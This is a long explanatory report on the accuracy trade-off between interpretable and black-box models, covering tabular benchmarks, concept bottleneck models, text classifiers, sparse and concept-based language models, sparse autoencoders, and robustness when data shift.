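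Tabular foundation models have since moved further ahead of boosted trees. In a small test by the consultancy AIMultiple, LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 0.855 on tables with 1,001 to 10,000 rows and a mix of numbers and categories, compared with 0.834 for CatBoost, the best older model. On larger mixed tables, LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 scored 0.892 and LightGBM scored 0.876. Boosted trees used to catch up as tables grew, but they did not in this test.

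The accuracy gap between interpretable models and boosted trees has not obviously widened since 2018, and on average scores it is still close to zero for a good GA2M. However, interpretable models have fallen further behind the best available black box. If EBMs do about as well as CatBoost on medium-sized mixed tables, AIMultiple's figures imply a gap of around two AUC points, or 200 more correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. This estimate is rough because many of the newest comparisons leave out interpretable models. Another recent benchmark did not include even logistic regression, an omission regretted in Mindful Modeler's newsletter article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*.

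Foundation models also weaken the case for restricting a model's form to reduce estimation error when data are scarce. They have already learned from earlier tables which patterns are common, so they can probably keep estimation error low without such a restriction. On AIMultiple's smallest tables, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.912 with purely numerical data, compared with 0.937 for LimiX-2. With mixed data, logistic regression reached only 0.775.

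### Can a foundation model be interpretable?

Miftachov and colleagues tried to open up the last step of a foundation model. Their method, KernelICL, takes TabICL and replaces its final layer with a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases:

ŷ(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y₁ to yₙ are the known outcomes, and the weights add up to 1. A past case has a large weight if the network places it close to the new one. If 20 past patients share the weight equally and 8 of them returned to hospital, the predicted risk is 40 per cent, and a doctor can look up all 20. The developers use a prediction's *perplexity*, roughly the number of past cases that share the weight, to measure how easy it is to inspect. On 55 TALENT data sets, KernelICL performed about as well as foundation models without this constraint.

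The doctor can see which patients determined the prediction, but not why they count as similar, because a large neural network computes the similarity in a way nobody can follow. By this report's definition, KernelICL is still a black box, but its last step is readable, which gives a reviewer more to check than an ordinary foundation model does.

GAMformer, a 2024 model that Miftachov and colleagues also describe, uses a foundation model to produce the curves of a GAM in a single pass. A person can follow the resulting GAM from input to output without understanding the network that produced it, much as one can read an EBM without retracing thousands of rounds of boosting. But the GAM's form restricts it in the same way as any other GAM.

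### Danish college admissions

Small differences in AUC are hard to judge without knowing their practical effects. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) worked out these effects for Danish higher education, where 25 to 30 per cent of students drop out. Most applicants get in on their average school grade, and some choose a second route in which people assess their applications. The researchers used earlier grades to predict who would finish their degree.

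| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average grade and study programme | up to 0.646 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.685 |
| Transformer, a neural network that reads each student's grades in sequence | 0.696 |

Boosted trees had no advantage over logistic regression. The transformer's lead of 1.1 points has a standard error of 0.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the transformer had more detailed data, since the two simpler models received only summaries of the grades. Giving the simpler models all the recorded data, including social background and details of the application, improved them by up to 1.2 points, about as much as switching to the transformer. Admissions offices could not lawfully use some of that data.

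Nielsen and colleagues then simulated cutting the number of places by 10 per cent, in line with a recent Danish reform. They used each method to choose which tenth of the admitted students in every programme to turn away. They could not include rejected applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have graduated. They estimate that using logistic regression instead of the current rankings would raise government revenue by $86 million a year, and that using the transformer would add another 136 graduates, worth a further $31 million a year.

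A gap of 1.1 AUC points is modest by the standards of the benchmarks above, but it means that 136 places a year go to students who finish rather than to students who drop out. Logistic regression, however, lets a rejected applicant see how each grade counted. Nielsen and colleagues consider it unclear whether a transformer could meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, which classes admissions systems as high-risk. They also point out that using any of these models brings most of the benefit.

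### Where a cost remains

The near-ties between EBMs and boosted trees suggest that strong interactions among three or more features are uncommon in ordinary tabular data. Where they do occur, an additive model can fail badly. The paper on CALMs includes an artificial data set in which a feature follows one of four curves, depending on the signs of two others. A plain GAM explained 48 per cent of the variation in the outcome, a GA2M 71 per cent and a CALM 99 per cent. More data would not fix the GA2M's poor fit, because no sum of pairwise terms can represent the pattern. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the same point about GAMs in general, but notes that they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small data sets.

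Large tables with little noise also favour black boxes, because extra rows cannot reduce a restricted model's approximation error and noise does little to narrow the gap. Billa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in symbolic regression, which did very well on small tables but was less competitive on large ones because it kept choosing short formulas. On large numerical tables, AIMultiple measured an average AUC of 0.996 for the best foundation models and 0.970 for XGBoost. This means that, of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the foundation models ranked 4 in the wrong order and XGBoost 30. However, these averages come from very few data sets.

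Limiting a model's size can reduce accuracy more than making it interpretable does. The paper that found the EBM level with XGBoost was mainly about two new models with a strict size limit, and their average AUC was 0.6 to 1.4 points below those of the EBM and the boosted trees. The larger gap is ten times LightGBM's lead over the EBM on real data. But small models do not always lose that much accuracy. Billa and colleagues tested an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree, and its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate.

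Average scores can also hide a loss of accuracy near the cut-off for a decision. The AUC gives equal weight to every pair of cases, but a Danish university cutting its intake by a tenth cares only about the bottom of the ranking, and a tax office with few inspectors cares only about the top. Two models with the same AUC can lead them to select quite different people. For example, the seven-point gap in the earlier study of house prices appeared only among the quarter of houses with the highest scores, although part of it may have been an artefact. An organisation with a fixed number of places or inspections should compare models at that cut-off.

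The remaining drawback is computing time. In Billa and colleagues' tests, finding the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long as fitting an ordinary tree, and IGANN was slower still. Fitting times are often short, though. A CALM took a median of 21 seconds to fit on a laptop, compared with 4 seconds for an EBM. That difference wouldn't be noticeable to a hospital that retrains its model once a year, but it might be to a company that refits thousands of models every night.

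## Accuracy on images, text and language

The near-ties in accuracy on tables depend on columns that are already meaningful. Hospital staff, for example, turn years of visits into one informative number, "past admissions", but nobody does this for a photograph or a sentence. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) add that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas much of the information in a picture or a sentence is in the arrangement of its pixels or words.

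A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A rule such as "if the pixel in row 90, column 110 is red, predict a cardinal" fails when the bird moves. A GAM would fit one curve to each number. It could learn that photographs of seabirds tend to be blue at the bottom, but it couldn't find a beak by adding up the effects of single pixels, because a beak can appear anywhere and at any size. Trees are limited in the same way, because each split tests one feature. A word carries more meaning than a pixel, so a model that only counts words can have some success with text. But it can't distinguish "not good, just expensive" from "good, just not expensive", because they contain the same words.

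Neural networks learn their own features, layer by layer, and Rudin grants that they outperform other methods on image and text problems when outcomes contain little noise. An interpretable model for these problems therefore has to let a network learn the features, then make either the features or the network understandable to people.

### From a photograph to a species

The concept bottleneck model tries to make the features readable. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It works in three steps:

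1. A deep network turns the photograph into 112 concept scores, one for each attribute on a list that includes wing colours and beak shapes.
2. For each species, a linear layer multiplies every concept score by a learned weight and adds up the results: s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂.
3. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

A birdwatcher can see which concepts counted towards "crow" and by how much. If "curved beak" has a high score but the beak is plainly straight, the birdwatcher can lower the score, and the software recalculates the species. But only the step from concepts to species is interpretable, because an ordinary deep network computes the concept scores from the pixels.

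Koh and colleagues trained it in three ways. The *independent* version learns the two halves separately, fitting the linear layer to the true concept labels. The *sequential* version trains the concept network first and then fits the linear layer to its predicted scores. The *joint* version trains everything at once and minimises

(error on species) + λ × (error on concepts)

With λ near zero this is an ordinary network, free to use the 112 scores however it likes. The researchers also graded arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. (There the last step was a small neural network, so even the path from concepts to grade was not linear.)

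| Model | Bird species, accuracy | Knee grade, typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck model lost no accuracy on the knee images. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list contains nearly everything the model needs. On the bird images, the model lost between 2.4 and 6.8 points of accuracy.

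I think the last row of the table is a fairer comparison than the row above it, because its network also had the concept labels but did not have to route its predictions through them. The joint bottleneck is 3.7 points worse than this network on birds. Its lead on knees shrinks to about the size of the variation between training runs, so some of the bottleneck's apparent benefit comes from the extra labels.

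### Where the accuracy goes

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because its list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in the pattern on the throat and no concept describes throats, no choice of weights will separate them. It can also lose accuracy because the network predicts the concepts badly. The independent model got 3.4 per cent of its concepts wrong, or about four per photograph.

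In this experiment, errors in predicting the concept labels must account for nearly all the lost accuracy, because the 112 correct labels together always identify the species. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels, and each species had a different combination.

However, those labels describe the species, not the individual photograph. A crow facing the camera still has labels for its hidden tail. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared them with online workers' labels for individual photographs. The two sets agreed on only about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs. The team then trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels alone. The best was right 37.5 per cent of the time, while published bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent.

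This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from something other than the concepts a person could see in the picture. But it is not a strict upper limit, because only one worker labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no label cannot record that a beak is slightly curved.

Concept scores are decimals, so they can carry information beyond whether a concept is present, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose photographs of one sparrow tend to score 0.91 for "brown wings" and photographs of another 0.87. A reader would take both as "yes", but the linear layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. A network can also recognise the species from its overall look and then give high scores to everything typical of that species, including a tail that is out of frame. Joint training makes leakage worse, because the concept scores are also adjusted to reduce the error on species.

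Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect by limiting how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then tested how well a linear layer could predict the species from the scores.

| What each concept score depends on | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 72% | 95.8% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| The same patch, trained jointly with species | 55% | 70.6% |
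| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

Some of this drop occurs because a small patch can miss legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing. But with 33-pixel patches, the concept scores were still fairly accurate, and species accuracy had dropped to roughly the level that the workers' labels supported. Joint training recovered 12 points of species accuracy but made the concepts much worse.

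Even with small patches, a score did not always measure the concept it was named after. Models trained on the species-wide labels often judged body, wing and tail concepts from a patch on the head. A variant called the concept embedding model stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as the visible score. In this model, blurring the relevant body part lowered the score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases.

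### Concepts that do no work

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more basic problem in many recent designs. These take a general-purpose image network, convert its output z into concept scores with one linear layer, and convert the scores into a prediction with another. But two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z

The training procedure can therefore find much the same classifier whatever the concepts are. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models were still more than 85 per cent accurate on a 100-class image data set. These models have the form of interpretable models, but a photograph's score for an unrelated term such as "jurisprudentes" does not explain its classification.

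The proposed remedy adds a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. This tends to expose the accuracy gap between a concept bottleneck and a plain linear classifier on the same image network. Training the bottleneck to imitate that classifier narrows the gap.

On the bird data, a model that displays concept scores alongside good predictions loses a few points of accuracy. A model whose predictions rest on concepts visible in the photograph seems to lose closer to thirty, at least with this list of concepts and these labels. Saralajew and colleagues do not think all leakage is bad, since it may compensate for an incomplete list of concepts, but they want researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

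### Newer bottlenecks

Labelling 112 attributes by hand is expensive, so most newer designs get their concepts from language models or from networks trained on captioned images. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports 75 to 78 per cent accuracy for three of these designs on undamaged bird photographs, and 69.8 per cent for one of the three on ImageNet, a standard data set with 1,000 classes. The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained in 2020 reached 82.5 per cent on the bird photographs. The comparison is loose because the underlying networks differ, but the newer bottlenecks have not overtaken the ordinary network.

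Using more concepts improves accuracy up to a point. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy almost stopped rising at 300 concepts, and 50 were enough for reasonable results.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use a black box to choose the concepts. They start with a large pool of features that software has found inside an image or text network, and train a black-box "teacher" on that network's output. They then repeatedly find the cases where the small bottleneck differs most from the teacher and add the feature that best accounts for the difference. On six image and two text data sets, the finished bottlenecks matched or nearly matched the teacher's accuracy, using about a tenth as many concepts as rival methods.

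This is the best result for bottlenecks so far, with two reservations. First, the teacher is a classifier on top of a frozen network, and a black box trained end to end might be more accurate than both the teacher and the bottleneck. Second, the features are named only after they are selected, and the person or program that works out what each one responds to can get it wrong. Checking a few dozen names is at least feasible, unlike checking thousands.

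### Star ratings from reviews

Text offers a wider choice of models, from word lists to language models. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared 26 combinations on one task, predicting an Amazon customer's star rating from the words of the review. They used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each star rating, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

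To place the models on a scale, they asked 20 experts to rank each type for simplicity, transparency and explainability, and combined the rankings with the number of parameters, meaning the numbers that training adjusts:

score = 0.2 × simplicity + 0.2 × transparency + 0.2 × explainability + 0.4 × parameters

Each quantity is a fraction of the highest value among the models. A higher score means a model is *harder* to interpret. A combination's score is the sum of its parts' scores. The table averages accuracy over the four categories. Every model in the table except VADER and BERT on their own uses TF-IDF, a way of counting words that gives less weight to common ones.

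| Model | Score (higher is less interpretable) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VADER, a list of words with positive or negative values | 0.20 | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 50.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.85 | 47.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 50.7% |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 1.00 | 54.6% |
| Small neural network | 1.07 | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression plus BERT's rating | 1.72 | 55.4% |
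| Naive Bayes plus BERT's rating | 1.85 | 43.9% |
| Support vector machine plus BERT's rating | 1.95 | 54.2% |
| Small neural network plus BERT's rating | 2.07 | 50.4% |

Accuracy does not fall steadily as interpretability rises. Atrey and colleagues describe a weak general trend with many exceptions, and in this table the trend nearly disappears without VADER, a tool designed for social media. Among models that had only the word counts, the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.3 points. BERT did about four points better than either, but its developers had already tuned it on other product reviews, so part of its lead comes from extra data. Star ratings are also noisy, so we would expect small gaps in accuracy if Rudin's argument is right.

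I don't put much weight on the scale itself. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the neural network has 67,845, so the parameter term is nearly zero for every model except BERT. Because the scale adds scores together, it also ranks a small network that takes word counts as input as harder to interpret than BERT, which few people who have tried to understand both would accept.

### Bottlenecks for language

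Concept bottlenecks also work for sorting text into categories. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, found that theirs were competitive with black boxes and sometimes better. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), however, notes that such models often lose accuracy because the concepts leave out information the task needs.

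Generating text is a much harder test than classifying it. The model has to repeatedly predict the next word, which can depend on almost any fact about grammar, history or the previous paragraph, so a list of 112 attributes would not be enough.

Proteins are an intermediate case, since a protein can be written as a long string using about twenty different letters, and biologists have names for many of its properties. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes models with up to 3 billion parameters and more than 700 concepts. These models predicted hidden letters about as well as ordinary protein models.

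### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace.

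The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

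The researchers understood a circuit for nested lists well enough to predict its mistakes. It calculated nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so they expected it to make errors on very long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, but the team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

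*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the same models further and finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. This makes the sparse models more useful to study, but no more efficient.

### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, is the largest recent attempt to build a readable language model for general use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a *diffusion* model, which fills in hidden words a block at a time.

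They first needed a list of concepts, so they built software that extracted more than 33,000 of them from millions of documents and labelled the training text. The model then works like a concept bottleneck. An ordinary network processes the text and produces a long list of numbers, h. A concept module splits h into three parts:

h = (known concepts) + (unknown concepts) + (remainder)

The last layer is linear, so each candidate word's score is an exact sum of contributions from these parts. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can contribute to any one word. A user can look up which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress individual concepts.

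Concepts account for about 88 per cent of the size of these contributions. This figure slightly overstates how interpretable the model is, because it includes the unknown concepts. These are unnamed features that the network learned for itself, and there are three times as many of them as known concepts. The other 12 per cent comes from the remainder, which has no interpretation. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the remainder out, but they kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. As with the birds, the network that computes the concept scores is itself a black box.

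To estimate how much the concept module reduces performance, they trained pairs of small models, one with the module and one without, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the reduction is small and does not grow with scale. The module makes up 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters and about 4 per cent of one with 8 billion, and it would make up under 1 per cent of a much larger model.

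On the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in computing cuts the prediction error (or *loss*) of models with the module by about 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary models that predict one word at a time. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest models, for which the module is too large and raises their loss. If so, the larger models are catching up with ordinary ones, and the trend doesn't show that interpretable models will eventually pull ahead. At full size, Steerling's loss was 2.72, a little worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

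Nor did they compare the finished model with an ordinary twin trained on the same data. They compared it with models from other developers, on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Average on seven tests | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
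| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 |
| LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model | 61.8 | 70.3 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 19.1 |

Steerling beats two of the six other models and scores about 6 points below their average, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Some of the shortfall is surely due to less training and some perhaps to the concept module. Nobody can say how much each contributes without an otherwise identical model that lacks the module. Steerling shows that a partly readable language model can be about as good as an ordinary one from a few years earlier, a level that weight-sparse models are far from reaching.

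### Reading a model that already exists

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in an existing black box. Single neurons are hard to interpret because networks represent more features than they have neurons, an effect called *superposition*, so each neuron usually helps represent several unrelated features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models at the time. Let x be the list of numbers at the model's middle layer for one token. An *encoder* calculates the strength of each of F features, where F is much larger than the length of x:

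fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The maximum switches a feature off whenever the expression is negative. A *decoder* then rebuilds x by adding up a fixed direction dᵢ for each active feature:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

with each direction scaled to length one. The left-hand term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with as few as it can. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in pictures. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, but about 65 per cent were active on none of the 10 million tokens in a sample.

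The reconstruction captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in x, so up to 35 per cent was missing. This normally does not harm performance, because the language model still uses the original x and the features only describe it. That description is incomplete, like any post-hoc explanation. If engineers want the model to use only what the features express, they have to replace x with the reconstruction, x̂, and the missing variation can then reduce performance.

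In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of one layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced those activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. This loss came from making just one layer readable, and the calculations before and after it remained opaque.

### The distance to the leading models

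The strongest public models in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are all black boxes. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Among interpretable models, Steerling-8B solves 8 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test that was already fairly hard for comparable ordinary models, and the weight-sparse models perform the simple task of choosing between closing brackets.

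No interpretable design has matched a leading black box at open-ended writing, long programming tasks or advanced mathematics. On images, the concept bottleneck models that come closest to a black box's accuracy either are built on a frozen black box or let information leak around their concepts. On tabular data, by contrast, a hospital can use an EBM and lose almost no accuracy compared with boosted trees.

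But Guide Labs trained Steerling in three weeks on 320 processors that were already several years old. An ordinary model trained with so little computing power would also be far behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

### Is it a matter of effort?

Defenders of interpretable models say that the whole accuracy gap may come from unequal effort. Thousands of engineers have spent a decade improving black boxes, while very few have worked on interpretable alternatives. Madsen and colleagues complain that researchers train the most capable model they can and then treat it as something to study but never redesign.

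According to Koh and colleagues, end-to-end networks became more accurate than early concept bottleneck models, such as two from 2009 that recognised faces and animals, and people concluded that using concepts reduced accuracy. When the team rebuilt the same idea with modern networks, most of the difference disappeared. Steerling's first long training run also suffered from two ordinary beginners' mistakes, as the schedule hid too many words towards the end and the data included too little mathematics and code. A short second run that corrected both raised the score on a broad knowledge test by about 17 points. Neither mistake had much to do with interpretability, and a second attempt at the whole project would presumably go better.

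Gao and colleagues list several inefficiencies in their sparse models that better engineering could reduce, such as neurons that stop responding during training. But it could not remove the mismatch between sparse models and hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. One common processor does about 989 trillion operations a second that way and only about 60 trillion by other means. Scattered weights don't fit into blocks, and a chip built for them would need extra space for wiring. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, and they do not expect to train a leading model this way.

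(The effort argument also cuts both ways. Another decade of work on interpretable models will be another decade of work on black boxes.)

The most useful evidence would come from training an interpretable and an ordinary language model with the same data, computation and amount of tuning, at 8 billion parameters and then at several larger sizes. If the gap between them stayed small and fixed, as the pairs of small models suggest, the defenders would have a strong case. The case would be stronger still if the interpretable model could work without its remainder, or if people could name most of its unknown concepts. For images, several expert birdwatchers could label each photograph with a much longer list of attributes. If the accuracy of a classifier that used only those labels rose from 37 per cent to near 80, then most of the accuracy lost by relying on labelled attributes in this data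 set was due to a poor list.

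## Why interpretable models might cope better, or worse, when data change

An interpretable model that is slightly less accurate on familiar data could be the better choice if it holds up better when the data change. The strongest reason to expect this is that a flexible model learns any pattern that helps on the training data, including quirks of one hospital or one year. A model with a restricted form can fit only the larger patterns, which are more likely to hold elsewhere. If experts chose its inputs, those patterns may also reflect what causes an illness or a loan default.

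A biology newsletter, *Issue #70 // Why Interpretable Models Outperform Black Boxes in Biology*, makes this last point about tumours that are short of oxygen. These tumours have a recognisable pattern of gene activity wherever doctors take the sample, so "the mechanism travels with the biology, not with the dataset." The newsletter acknowledges that some mechanisms do depend on context.

### What the claim rests on

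Researchers have claimed greater robustness for interpretable models more often than they have tested it, and some of the evidence they cite concerns something else. Dziugaite and colleagues mention a study that found that more interpretable models "generalize better", but in machine learning that usually means doing well on new cases from the same source. Semenova and colleagues write that researchers have used Rashomon sets to improve robustness under distribution shift. But in the two works they cite, researchers trained diverse ensembles of models, which are harder to read than any single member.

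*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models that are good before a small covariate shift remain nearly as good after it. A simple version of the reasoning uses a classical bound, under which a model's accuracy can change by no more than d, a suitable distance between the old and new data. At worst, a model within θ of the best loses d while another model gains d, so the first is still within θ + 2d of the best on the new data. But this reasoning applies equally to boosted trees and rule lists, so it gives neither an advantage.

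Other researchers are more doubtful. Singh and Varshney (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, found that no type of model did well on all five criteria. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) treats decision trees as vulnerable to shift, like most models, and proposes training them to do well under the worst plausible change. Dimitriadis and colleagues consider it largely unknown whether interpretable models behave differently from black boxes on data unlike their training data. The argument that interpretable models are more robust therefore depends mostly on the mechanisms that would make them so.

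### Fewer inputs that can break

A broken input affects a model's predictions only if the model uses that input. Suppose each input independently has a 2 per cent chance of breaking each year, for example because a laboratory changes its units. A model with 5 inputs then has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one break in a year (1 − 0.98⁵), and a model with 100 inputs has about an 87 per cent chance.

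But if all the inputs have equal influence, one broken input affects a fifth of the small model and only a hundredth of the large one. On average, each model loses 2 per cent of its working inputs per year. The small model usually gets through a year undisturbed, but is occasionally badly disrupted. The large one is nearly always slightly disrupted. Hoadley, the designer of credit scores who had challenged Breiman, preferred to spread the risk. His advice, which the statistician David Hand quotes, was "don't make any variable dominant", since any variable might change.

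Irrelevant inputs are a stronger reason to prefer a small model. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied linear models with two kinds of input: *signal* features that determine the label and *nuisance* features that are irrelevant to it. They considered shifts that change only the nuisance features. Under certain conditions, the probability that such a shift makes the model misclassify a case is at least

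1 − e^(−Γ)

where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features the model uses.

A model may use irrelevant inputs because some training labels are wrong. To fit a mislabelled photograph, a network has to use accidental details. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which region was a spurious clue to the label. Among networks that had memorised wrong labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. With correct labels, the two kinds of accuracy rose together. In simulations with wrong labels, adding training data improved in-distribution accuracy but reduced out-of-distribution accuracy.

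A three-rule list avoids this problem because it can't memorise thousands of wrong labels. A black box can largely avoid it too. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data completely, for instance by stopping training early, the two kinds of accuracy rose together again, although less closely than with correct labels.

Dropping inputs can also remove useful information. Nastl and Hardt compared models trained only on likely causes of the outcome with models trained on every available input (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024). On all 16 tabular tasks, the models trained on every input were more accurate before and after the shift.

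Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute results like this to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a hospital may not record poverty, but missed appointments and type of insurance give clues to it. A model without those inputs cannot adjust when a hospital in a poorer district uses it. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that several of the supposedly causal inputs in Nastl and Hardt's study were unstable, while some non-causal ones were stable. A model with fewer inputs is therefore not necessarily more stable, because the stability of the inputs matters more than their number.

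### Straight lines and flat trees

Models also differ in what they predict for values outside the range of the training data. Suppose the hospital stays in the training data last up to 20 days and cost $1,000 a day. For a 30-day stay, a linear model predicts $30,000. A tree puts that stay in the same group as the longest training stays and predicts about $20,000. Boosted trees have the same limit, because they add up the predictions of many trees, and each tree's prediction stops changing beyond the training range. If each day still costs $1,000, the linear model is right and the trees are about $10,000 too low.

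A straight line can also be badly wrong, for instance about the dialysis patients in the readmission data, who had many outpatient visits but a lower risk. A logistic regression trained at a clinic where nobody has more than 5 visits might start from a score of −2.3 and add 0.1 per visit. It would give a dialysis patient with 150 visits a score of 12.7, or a risk of more than 99.99 per cent. A tree whose prediction stays flat beyond 5 visits would give a score of −1.8, or a risk of 14 per cent, which is probably still too high but much less harmful.

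Many interpretable models don't continue their curves' trends beyond the range of the training data. An EBM's curves are sums of small trees, so they go flat there. The splines in CoGA2M, a model by Dimitriadis and colleagues, also stay level beyond their range, and only some of the model's simple linear and product terms keep changing.

Dimitriadis and colleagues were more interested in gaps in the middle of the data. Suppose the training data include young patients on and off a drug but only old patients who are off it. Old age adds 1.0 to the risk score and the drug adds 0.5. An additive model predicts 1.5 for an old patient on the drug, even though the training data include no such patients. A tree that splits on age first can't then split the old patients by drug, because none of them took it, so it predicts 1.0. The additive model is right if the two effects add up. If the drug is especially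 dangerous in old age, both models underestimate the risk.

Smooth curves can help with gaps in a similar way, by joining the data on either side without a sudden jump. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit smoothness for CoGA2M's behaviour in their test, which the next section covers. But they switched off the usual penalty on rough curves, so any smoothness had to come from other parts of the design, such as coarse splines with only 4 knots.

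### Building in knowledge

A model's designers can also use knowledge that is missing from the training data. A *monotone constraint* prevents a prediction from moving in the wrong direction as an input increases. For example, a hospital might require that predicted risk never falls as past admissions rise. Then, even if ten frequently admitted patients happen to do well one year, the model can't predict a lower risk for a patient because of more past admissions.

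The constraint protects the model only if the belief behind it is correct. Many doctors would have guessed that more outpatient visits always mean more risk, but this was not true for the dialysis patients. Developers can also put monotone constraints on boosted trees, so this protection does not require an interpretable model.

The designer of a concept bottleneck model builds in knowledge by choosing which concepts its predictions may depend on. A bird's beak has the same shape in front of a forest or a lake, so a classifier that uses beak shape should stay accurate when the background changes. But the network that recognises the beak may rely on the background, and the background can also influence the result through leakage.

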